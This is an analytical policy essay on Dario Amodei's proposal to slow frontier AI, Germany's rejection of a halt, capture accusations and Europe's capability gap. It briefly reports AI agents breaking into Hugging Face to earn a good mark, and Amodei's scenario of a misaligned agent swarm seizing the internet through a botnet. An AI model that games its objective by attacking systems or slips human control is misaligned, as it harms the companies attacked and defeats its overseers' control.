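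Even a European frontier model would not end the dependence. In October 2025 Wildberger described a supply chain that runs from rare earths and chip design to servers and cables. A model trained in Europe on American chips would be safe from an order like the one in June, because no American company could switch it off, but its developer could still lose the supply of chips for the next model. Merz's ambition to control everything from hardware to software follows from this remaining dependence, and it makes the ministry's task far larger than building a few good models.

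If sovereignty means secure access, building AI is not the only way to achieve it. An authority running an open-weight model itself, or a company with suppliers in several countries, could have kept working through the American order in June. Neither protection is complete. The best open-weight model may be weaker than the best rented one, and its developer may decide not to publish the next. These limits matter a great deal to people defending a power grid against attackers with better tools, but much less to an office that uses AI to summarise letters. Secure access requires money, machines and skilled staff, but not a European frontier model. Much of it would remain possible under a halt, because models already published would go on working.

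Europe needs even less of its own AI industry to set rules, since the AI Act already binds American developers. Wildberger warned in March that those who do not build will find others setting the standards. The warning has some force, because regulators need people who understand the technology, and such people tend to gather where companies build it. But a testing institute can employ them too, and no European rule would have restored access in June.

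The argument is therefore strongest for a limited set of uses, such as cyber defence, in which Europe could not go without the best available model even for a few weeks. For those uses, it gives a good reason to keep developing AI in Europe, but no reason to object if American companies slow down while Europeans carry on. It also leaves out the danger from AI itself. Someone could accept everything the ministers say about dependence and still prefer a halt if they thought that losing control of advanced AI was the greater risk. The ministry would have to compare the two dangers to show that a halt is not viable, and its reported remarks do not do this.

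## The case for slowing: Amodei's proposal and what it asks

The German ministers treat dependence on foreign companies as the main danger of AI, while Amodei worries more about the technology itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks AI companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he says progress would still seem fast under his plan. He wrote in a personal capacity, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, but he used the essay to commit Anthropic to the first part of the plan.

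### Why slow down now?

One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing AI development is recursive self-improvement. He says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more of the work of building the next ones. He fears that if this continues unchecked, people may no longer be able to understand and control the results. Later evidence supports his claim about speed. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The effect is large, but humans still direct the work, and Amodei says AI cannot yet build its successors alone.

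His other reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. He concedes that it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries about a swarm of agents that is just as misaligned and more capable. In 6 to 12 months, he writes, such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

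Amodei presents this as a worry, not a calculated estimate. The scenario assumes that capabilities keep growing quickly and that alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, does not improve much. Defenders would also have better tools by then. But the scenario does not require a malicious AI, since the agents in July attacked a company only to get a good mark. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to check the forecast.

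People had proposed slowing AI before, notably in a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can examine. He argues that if a slowdown gained an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants to use AI.

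This explains why extra time is more useful now than it was in 2023, but not why a year or two should be enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which models how AI may develop, thinks it would take many years to learn how to align a superintelligence with high confidence (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Amodei's own figures create another difficulty. He wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (reported in Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). He also says the United States can keep its lead under coordinated pacing, but a delay of one or two years would use up that lead unless China joined in or export controls on chips held it back.

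### The three steps

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not follow strictly in order. The first is to place embedded evaluators in every frontier company. These outside assessors, from groups such as METR, would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help judge the alignment of its models, including how it trains them. Amodei regards this step as the key to the plan, because a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can verify it. Anthropic immediately committed to it without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. In October the company agreed to an assessment by METR, and by the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators.

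Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside some banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He expects that if they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs there.

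Amodei's call for a legal requirement addresses part of this, but not the question of pay. Until such a law exists, Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted. METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer showed that access can still be useful without legal power.

The second step, coordination among democracies, would bind frontier companies in democratic countries to common safety standards and to limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Parekh explains that Amodei considered two kinds of limit in September: a cap on the compute companies use to research new capabilities, and a rule against models that pass a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security. Anthropic could not take this step alone, and no industry agreement existed when the essay appeared.

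Competition law is a serious obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking it. A contributor to Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages AI companies from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. The same article cites a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably do so too, but such a promise has no effect until somebody brings the companies together. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

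The third step is global coordination, in which the United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments and find ways to verify that everyone complies. It would bind states, and none had signed up to it when the essay appeared. In November Amodei described the step as cooperation with China on AI safety while the United States keeps its export controls. This step is the closest to the digital ministry's position, since the ministry also wants rules that include both the United States and China.

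### Agreement on a halt

Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators should confirm they have done so. He was blunter in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

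Amodei and the ministry therefore both reject a halt, which his essay had ruled out before the ministry first responded. The ministry rejected it with Europe's sovereignty in mind. Amodei does so because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed powerful AI could be made safe. The ministry attached no such condition to its rejection.

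The difference between slowing and stopping is less clear for an individual model. A company can pause work on one model for months while AI development as a whole continues, and OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September. Amodei wants governments to be able to order such pauses. If the ministry's spokesperson meant to reject these too, the disagreement with Amodei was real, but nothing in the reported remarks suggests that the spokesperson was referring to them.

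### The draft law of November 2026

Amodei's demands grew quickly over the year. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for compulsory testing of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The government would be able to block a model's deployment if tests showed unacceptable risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. By November, Amodei wanted the state to be able to stop training as well. The second essay outlines a law with five principles.

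1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but would have to follow a defined procedure.
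3. **Embedded evaluators.** The law would oblige all frontier companies to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reached certain capability thresholds without corresponding progress in safety and security could not go into training or use.

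In September, Amodei left open whether to use capability thresholds or compute caps. In the fifth principle he settles on thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. A threshold works only if an agency can judge whether safety has improved enough, and Lifland expects such judgments to be contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. An agency could measure compute more easily, but a cap would slow careful and careless companies alike.

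Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants the law to set a minimum standard for the United States and leave states free to go further in most areas. Companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Anthropic has taken several steps of its own, which Amodei calls experiments, not permanent commitments. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research into more capable successors, though safety and security teams may use it immediately. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of building it, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The company wanted to improve its models' alignment and better protect their trained parameters, and it will wait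 longer if it is not satisfied by January.

Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from work on capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following. They and the company's own models have helped find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.

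These measures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Amodei notes that six weeks is a long time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the measures would probably have little effect on the pace of AI. Lifland and his colleagues estimated how long each one would delay two milestones, the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat low.

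Even the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle values from very uncertain projections, which generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delays are still much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. To gain that much time, the agency would have to make the wait considerably longer or use its power to block models, and the outline gives no figures for how often it should block them.

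### Supporters and critics

Amodei's phrase was already in circulation when he used it. On 30 July, O'Callahan (2026) explained in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* why he had signed a petition of that name. The petition called for preparations to make a slowdown possible if necessary, according to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further shortly before Amodei's essay. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, as quoted by Sloan (2026) in *Pacing consensus*.

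Two of Amodei's main competitors backed him within days. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted "Dario is right" on his platform X. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the company was considering slowing down. Parekh also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as supporters, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a dissenter.

None of this was binding: Musk's post contained no promise, and Altman spoke only of considering a slowdown. OpenAI's pause in training is better evidence that the company meant it. On 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own. It proposes shared limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, which developers would raise only as safeguards prove effective. But it specifies no role for governments and no waiting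 period, so the two companies agree on the general direction but not on who should enforce the limits.

Some critics suspect the companies of serving their own interests, while others, including the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, complain that Amodei asks for far too little. Mowshowitz supports Amodei on liability and on leaving states free to pass stricter laws, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

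Mowshowitz's main target is the strategy Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic tries to succeed commercially with responsible practices so that competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz argues that a company at the front of the field also makes its competitors develop AI faster, which is not worth it if the practices they copy are not good enough. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a leading company accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

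Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. Experience with today's models cannot settle whether the same care would be enough for systems much more capable than their makers.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he imagines a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After the second essay, he revised the figure to 85. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, for a total wait of 84 days. Even this overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with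 the previous model during each wait.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiations on an international slowdown would follow. The ministry therefore rejected something in September that is much closer to Häggström and Lifland's position than to Amodei's.

### What the plan would ask of Europe

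A European developer below the frontier would have to do very little. Parekh reports that the draft law covers only companies at or near the frontier, and the waiting period applies only to frontier models that are significantly more capable than earlier ones. A company such as Mistral could keep training at full speed, without evaluators in its offices, as long as its models stayed clearly behind the best. Amodei had already asked legislators repeatedly to spare smaller companies that do not work at the frontier, as another article in Lawfare notes.

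The German government wants at least three European frontier laboratories, but the plan would start to restrict these companies just as they caught up. How much it would restrict them depends on where the law sets the threshold, which the published principles leave open.

- If the law covers whoever is close to the best models of the day, a European laboratory would be free until it had nearly drawn level.
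- If it uses a fixed level of capability, the laboratory would meet the same safety requirements as the Americans, perhaps years after them. By then it could copy safety methods that they had published.
- If it uses a compute threshold, as Amodei proposed for testing in June, it could also catch a company that spends a great deal on training and still produces a mediocre model.

European customers would notice the plan sooner than European developers. When Anthropic holds back a release, a German company that rents its models has to wait for the new one. The company keeps the models it already uses, so there is no loss of access like the one in June.

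The plan would require more of European governments. According to Parekh, Amodei also intends his principles for laws outside the United States. In Europe, the EU would have to write most of them into law, and Germany would argue for or against them in Brussels. To reach the American companies, the EU would have to make them accept evaluators and waiting periods as a condition of selling to European customers. It might also need to relax its competition rules if European companies joined an agreement to slow down.

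Joining Amodei's coalition could complicate Germany's foreign policy. The Decoder described the cooperation proposed in his June essay as an alliance of democracies that uses supply chains and export controls to separate itself from autocracies. Germany would tie itself more closely to American technology policy while trying to depend less on American technology. Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would preserve the United States' lead, which makes the proposal less appealing to a government that wants Europe to catch up.

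None of the three steps or five principles would require Germany to give up its data centres, its use of open-weight models or its support for European laboratories. But the ministry could reasonably ask what Europe would get in return. The three steps do not guarantee European customers continued access to American models. Under the draft law, companies would share sensitive details of serious incidents with independent evaluators or regulators, but it is not settled whether a German body such as the planned AISI Deutschland would be among them.

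## The objection that a slowdown protects American companies

In the week after the ministry spoke, several people in European business, politics and research said that American AI companies wanted a slowdown to protect their own position. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) gathered these remarks for Reuters on 18 September in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*, and later accounts repeat them. The speakers are all suspicious of Anthropic and its American rivals but accuse them of different things, and some of the accusations are much easier to defend than others.

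### The accusations

Mistral said in a statement that some incumbents were using the moment to consolidate their market position and were pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over competitors". It noted that the risks had been clear for months, implying that the alarm was conveniently timed. The timing is weak evidence for Mistral's claim, since Amodei had already called for compulsory testing in June. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the September essay appeared.

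Roland Lescure, the French minister who had called for European technological sovereignty alongside Wildberger in June, described the plan as "making everyone behind them slow down so they can stay in first place." He said he could clearly see the companies' self-interest.

At a technology event in Paris on 16 September, Raphael Auphan, chief operating officer of the Swiss privacy software company Proton, called the American initiative "totally self-serving" and said the companies wanted to keep people dependent on their services. His charge fits the plan least well, because if the best models improve more slowly, other suppliers have more time to offer something comparable and customers can leave more easily. Auphan would be right only if the rules also held back those other suppliers.

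Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, a German start-up that develops image-generating models, objected to enforcing a gap between large laboratories and newcomers. He said that "arbitrary thresholds will chill open innovation at or near the frontier". Unlike the other critics, he could be right even if Amodei is sincere.

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI at the Technical University of Darmstadt, called the proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. He argued that regulation no longer deserves the name if a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous, choose their own inspectors and demand an exemption from competition law.

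### What the ministry did not allege

The same Reuters report mentions the digital ministry shortly after Lescure, but the published accounts of the ministry's remarks contain no attack on anyone's motives. Its spokesperson had taken the developers' warnings seriously and spoken of an entirely new threat, 凤凰网 reported. The dts report, *Bundesregierung gegen Drosselung der KI-Entwicklung in Europa*, describes the government as sceptical of the American initiative, which is a judgment about the proposal rather than the people behind it. At the end of September, Wildberger warned that Germany was growing more dependent in a field dominated by American companies, according to *Minister fürchtet wachsende Abhängigkeit von außereuropäischer KI* (2026). His complaint was about market power, which does not imply that the companies are dishonest.

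The ministry had good reason not to question the developers' motives. It relied on their warnings to argue for new policy and international oversight, and dismissing those warnings as a commercial manoeuvre would have weakened its argument. Its objection to a halt, that Europe would lack strong models of its own, applies whether or not Amodei was sincere.

Daniel Abbou, head of Germany's AI industry association, came closest to the ministry's view. He told Reuters that the debate was irrelevant for European companies, which first had to catch up technologically.

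### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the accusers have interests of their own. Mistral competes with Anthropic and wants governments and customers to believe that Europe needs a frontier developer. In October its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Lescure belongs to a government that wants a strong European AI industry, and Mistral is French. Proton benefits when customers worry about American services. Kersting is an academic and has the least obvious commercial stake of the five.

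In May, well before Amodei's essay, the heads of seven European technology companies, including the chip equipment maker ASML, also called for the EU to reduce and simplify its AI rules, according to Reuters' *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026). Amodei's call for more rules would have met resistance in European industry whatever people thought of his reasons.

Mistral has a motive for saying that compliance costs would hurt it, but it could still be right, and it is the company most likely to know. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* puts Mistral's reported revenue at less than 1% of Anthropic's, so a compliance bill that Anthropic would hardly notice could seriously hurt Mistral.

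Several American writers with no AI model to sell share the suspicion, so it cannot be dismissed as the envy of European competitors. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they hinder it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI, although he thinks President Trump is a fool to say that AI needs no regulation.

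### Can a plan that binds the leaders first entrench them?

Lescure's description does not fit a company in Mistral's position, since the plan would leave it free to narrow the gap.

The description fits the leaders better. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the AI race, and if all the frontier companies slow down together, whoever is ahead is more likely to stay ahead. Amodei presents this as a benefit, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI, Google and xAI would have the most to lose if the ranking stayed the same, yet Altman, Hassabis and Musk all agreed with him. Their agreement is easier to explain if they think the risk is real, or if they expect the plan to protect all four companies from newcomers, than if the plan serves Anthropic alone.

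The exemption Amodei offers small companies would create the threshold that Brooks fears, because the law would have to define which companies count as small. A start-up approaching that threshold would have to consider the tests, evaluators and waiting periods it would face after crossing it. It might decide to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

Developers of open-weight models have a further problem, because once they publish a model's parameters, they cannot add a filter to other people's copies. Anthropic can put a new filter in front of a model on its own servers, as it did with Fable 5 in June. A requirement for effective safeguards could therefore favour companies that keep their models closed, even if the law treats everyone alike. Legislators may still decide to accept that, because an attacker can also remove the safeguards from a published model. Brooks shows that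 a threshold harms competition, but does not show that the harm is too great.

The critics' best evidence is the request for an exemption from competition law. Few customers would object to companies sharing safety tests, but Amodei also wants the companies to agree on a slower pace. On 18 September plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They argue that a joint slowdown deprives customers of the benefits of competition to improve models, according to a machine-written summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界. The plaintiffs would need more evidence than the executives' statements, because executives can publicly support a slowdown without having agreed to carry one out.

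Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. They do not reject safety talks between the companies, but they propose another way to organise them. It would be simpler for the state to set the speed limit, because companies that obey a law do not need permission to agree on the same limit among themselves. Amodei's November outline moves in that direction.

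The November outline also answers part of Kersting's criticism, since compulsory outside testing would stop the companies from deciding alone what was dangerous. Until legislators pass such a law, his description is fairly accurate, because Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to prevent one of the largest accounting frauds in American history. The comparison is harsh on METR, which took no payment from OpenAI for its summer investigation and published findings that embarrassed the company.

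### Anthropic's reply and the costs it accepted

Amodei anticipated the accusation in his September essay, writing that Anthropic had long argued for regulation even when this led people to accuse it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. That record does not refute the last charge, because a company seeking to capture its regulator would also ask for rules.

Sacrifices by the companies are more persuasive evidence against the objection. In his second essay, Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. When the Europeans spoke in September, the only new commitment they could point to was the one on embedded evaluators. Larger sacrifices followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the postponed training. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work from the teams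 that push the frontier (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The six-week postponement is a real concession to competitors, since a company three months ahead would lose half its lead. The delay does little to slow AI as a whole, which is a reason to criticize the policy, but that doesn't show that Anthropic gave up nothing.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors did not seem alarmed, though one day's rise cannot establish what they thought of the delay, since other news may have moved the share price. Eleven days earlier, the company had completed the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion. The offering supports Karpf's point in September that Amodei was not worried enough to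 put off going public.

Amodei's motive is hard to determine because, by his own account, his "Race to the Top" works best when Anthropic leads. He therefore has both a safety reason and a financial reason to want to stay ahead, and they lead to much the same decisions. The two would lead to different decisions only if safety meant Anthropic losing its lead for good, and six weeks is too short for that.

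### Does the motive matter?

Even if the critics are right about Amodei's motives, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR's account of how they did it does not depend on anything Anthropic says. The UK AI Security Institute also found dangerous behaviour in its own tests, most of it by an Anthropic model. A company inventing a threat to hurt its rivals would be unlikely to choose evidence that makes its own product look bad.

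Self-interest matters more when outsiders have to take Amodei's word for a claim. Readers therefore have reason to somewhat discount his forecast about a swarm of agents taking over the internet. His claim that AI is speeding up work inside Anthropic has more support, because the company invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, and METR confirmed a large acceleration.

Some people who share Amodei's fears have little to gain from saying so. Days before the September essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, agreed and put the chance of this above 10% within ten years. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) recounts both statements and sees existential risk as Anthropic's marketing.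 That could explain Hubinger's statement, since he still works there, but it does not explain why Coxon resigned. It also leaves worried developers no way to prove they are sincere, since any warning would count as advertising.

Motive matters more in deciding who should write the rules. Karpf distrusts the companies as much as Mistral does, but he wants the government to regulate them more firmly. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer protection agency. Khan says the agency could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm. If the leading companies are shaping the rules in their own favour, a more independent regulator is at least as good a remedy as faster development in Europe.

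### European support for a slowdown

Some prominent Europeans did not share the suspicion. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, had publicly backed a slower pace that same week. Reuters listed her among policymakers with "similar concerns", but reported her saying only that the EU's AI rules put the bloc in a position to shape global efforts against the risks. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who has no AI company to protect, thinks Amodei wants to slow down far too little.

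Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote on X that it was time to accelerate, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company in July. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, so it benefits when more developers publish them. But Delangue endorsed Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. A European government could also support this proposal without asking any European developer to slow down.

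## Would a slower frontier help or hurt Europe's independence?

The digital ministry expects more AI development to make Europe more independent, and some European companies suspect that a slowdown would keep them behind the Americans. Whether either is right depends on how far behind Europe is, how fast it is advancing and which developers would slow down.

### Where Europe stood in late 2026

Europe's strongest model, Mistral's Large 4, is a long way from the frontier. Mistral released it as a preview on 6 October 2026 and as an open-weight model at the end of the month. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles an Intelligence Index from nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. When it published version 5 on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 57. Artificial Analysis' page *Mistral* lists Large 4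 at 26 on a slightly revised version of the index. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 36, and the best Chinese open-weight models score 32.

These scores depend heavily on the choice of tests. In early October the preview of Large 4 had 38 points on an older version of the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). On the new version the same preview has 25. Other open-weight models also lost ground. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 behind on the new one. One likely reason is that 60% of the new index uses questions or answers that developers cannot see and so cannot prepare their models for. The new tests are also different and in some cases harder, so it is difficult to say how much secrecy contributed.

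Mistral ranks behind its Chinese competitors on both versions of the index. On the older version, Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, but it trailed open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*).

Mistral used to rank much closer to the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into a single score. Mistral's first Large model ranked third of 43 tracked models when it came out in February 2024 (Epoch AI, *Mistral Large*). Its successor ranked fourth of 68 that July (Epoch AI, *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)*). By May 2025, the company's newest model ranked 25th of 115 (Epoch AI, *Mistral Medium 3*).

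The fall in rank exaggerates Mistral's decline, because the field had grown and Medium 3 was not from Mistral's largest class of model. The scores are a better guide. Mistral went from 120 points to 133 in a little over 14 months, or about 11 points a year. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Mistral was therefore improving at roughly four fifths of the frontier's speed, but still falling behind. The comparison is rough, since it uses only two Mistral models and the two periods only partly overlap.

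Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 from investors including Samsung, at a valuation above €21 billion, 商傳媒 reported. A year earlier it was valued at nearly €12 billion. But Anthropic raised more than 20 times that €3 billion in its November share offering. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained Large 4 in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Mistral puts the number of chips at 3,800.

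Europe's share of the world's compute is small and has probably shrunk. Epoch AI found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15%, while Germany and France had marginal shares. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe now has about 5% of global AI compute, down from 6–7% in early 2025. It projects about the same share in 2031, although the amount of compute would grow a great deal. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that all the publicly reported major AI data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, together appear to contain less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic.

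Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of the compute in Europe therefore belongs to American companies, and the 5% probably overstates what Europeans control.

Governments have supported several projects of their own, most of them modest:

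- **Soofi S** is an open-weight language model for German, which six research institutes and two start-ups developed with about €20 million from the economics ministry. They trained it on up to 1,024 chips at a Deutsche Telekom computing centre in Munich, according to Ermisch (2026), in *AI made in Germany*. It did better than similar models on German-language tasks, and its training data are public, which is rare. Nobody presents it as a competitor to the frontier models.
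- **Jupiter** is a public supercomputer in Jülich, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. That is several times the number Mistral used for Large 4, but scientists from many fields share the machine.
- **The agreement with Mistral and SAP** concerns the use of AI in public administration. In 2025 France and Germany announced that they would work with Mistral and the German software company SAP on tools for tasks such as checking invoices and drafting documents. They planned a binding agreement by mid-2026 and the first uses between 2026 and 2030, according to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025).

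The agreement could give Mistral a large and reliable customer, which European developers often lack, but it does not directly fund a frontier model. Of the three projects, only Jupiter adds much compute, and none involves nearly as much money as private investors have put into Mistral.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters who slows down. It measures Europe's gap in months of progress at today's frontier speed, so a gap of 12 means the leaders would need a year at their present pace to advance from Europe's best model to their own.

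gap after *t* months = starting gap + (frontier speed − European speed) × *t*

Suppose Europe starts 12 months behind the frontier and moves at 80% of the frontier's current speed. If nobody slows down, the leaders make 24 months of progress in the next two years and Europe makes 19.2, so the gap grows by 4.8 months.

| Who slows down | Frontier speed | European speed | Gap after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
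| Nobody | 1 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| Only the leaders, to half of today's frontier speed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Everyone, to half of their own speed | 0.5 | 0.4 | 14.4 |
| Europe alone, which halts | 1 | 0 | 36 |

The ministry is right about a European halt, which would triple the gap. If only the leaders slowed down, the gap would shrink by more than half. Amodei's plan resembles this case because it binds only companies at or near the frontier. A worldwide halt would leave the gap at 12, so Europe could not catch up but would not fall further behind.

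A general slowdown is harder to judge. At the end of the two years, Europe would be 14.4 months behind, compared with 16.8 if nobody slowed. But it would be moving at a speed of only 0.4, so it would need another 36 months to reach the level the leaders had at that point, compared with 21 without a slowdown. The size of the gap matters more to a government worried about the relative power of Europe and the United States, while the wait matters more to a hospital that wants a European model as good as the American one it already rents.

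The leaders would also have to slow down a lot before Europe gained on them. In the example, the gap shrinks only if the frontier moves more slowly than 0.8, so that the leaders lose more than 4.8 months of progress in two years. The measures in Amodei's November essay would probably not achieve this. Lifland estimates that even the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. If the leaders lost two months in the example, Europe would finish 14.8 months behind, which is two months better than with no slowdown but still worse than at the start. Lifland's figure is for the delay to a milestone and fits the example only loosely, but it suggests that a slowdown of the kind under discussion would neither rescue European developers nor harm them much.

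The result depends heavily on Europe's speed. Mistral's record up to May 2025 fits the example's guess of 0.8 fairly well, but one large training run can change that estimate. On the current Intelligence Index, Mistral's Medium 3.5 scores 5 and Large 4 scores 26. If Mistral can repeat that jump, Europe may already be gaining on the leaders. If Large 4 was a single expensive effort, the gap will widen again with the next American models. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* tracks each country's best models on one continuous scale, and a few more Mistral releases on it would give a much better estimate.

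### How much of Europe's speed is its own?

The example assumes that European developers would keep their pace if the leaders slowed down. They may slow down too, because they learn from the frontier. They can study and adapt open-weight models, copy published methods, and rent American models to write code and run experiments. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch, without using another developer's parameters, but it could still have used other developers' methods. It also offers customers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

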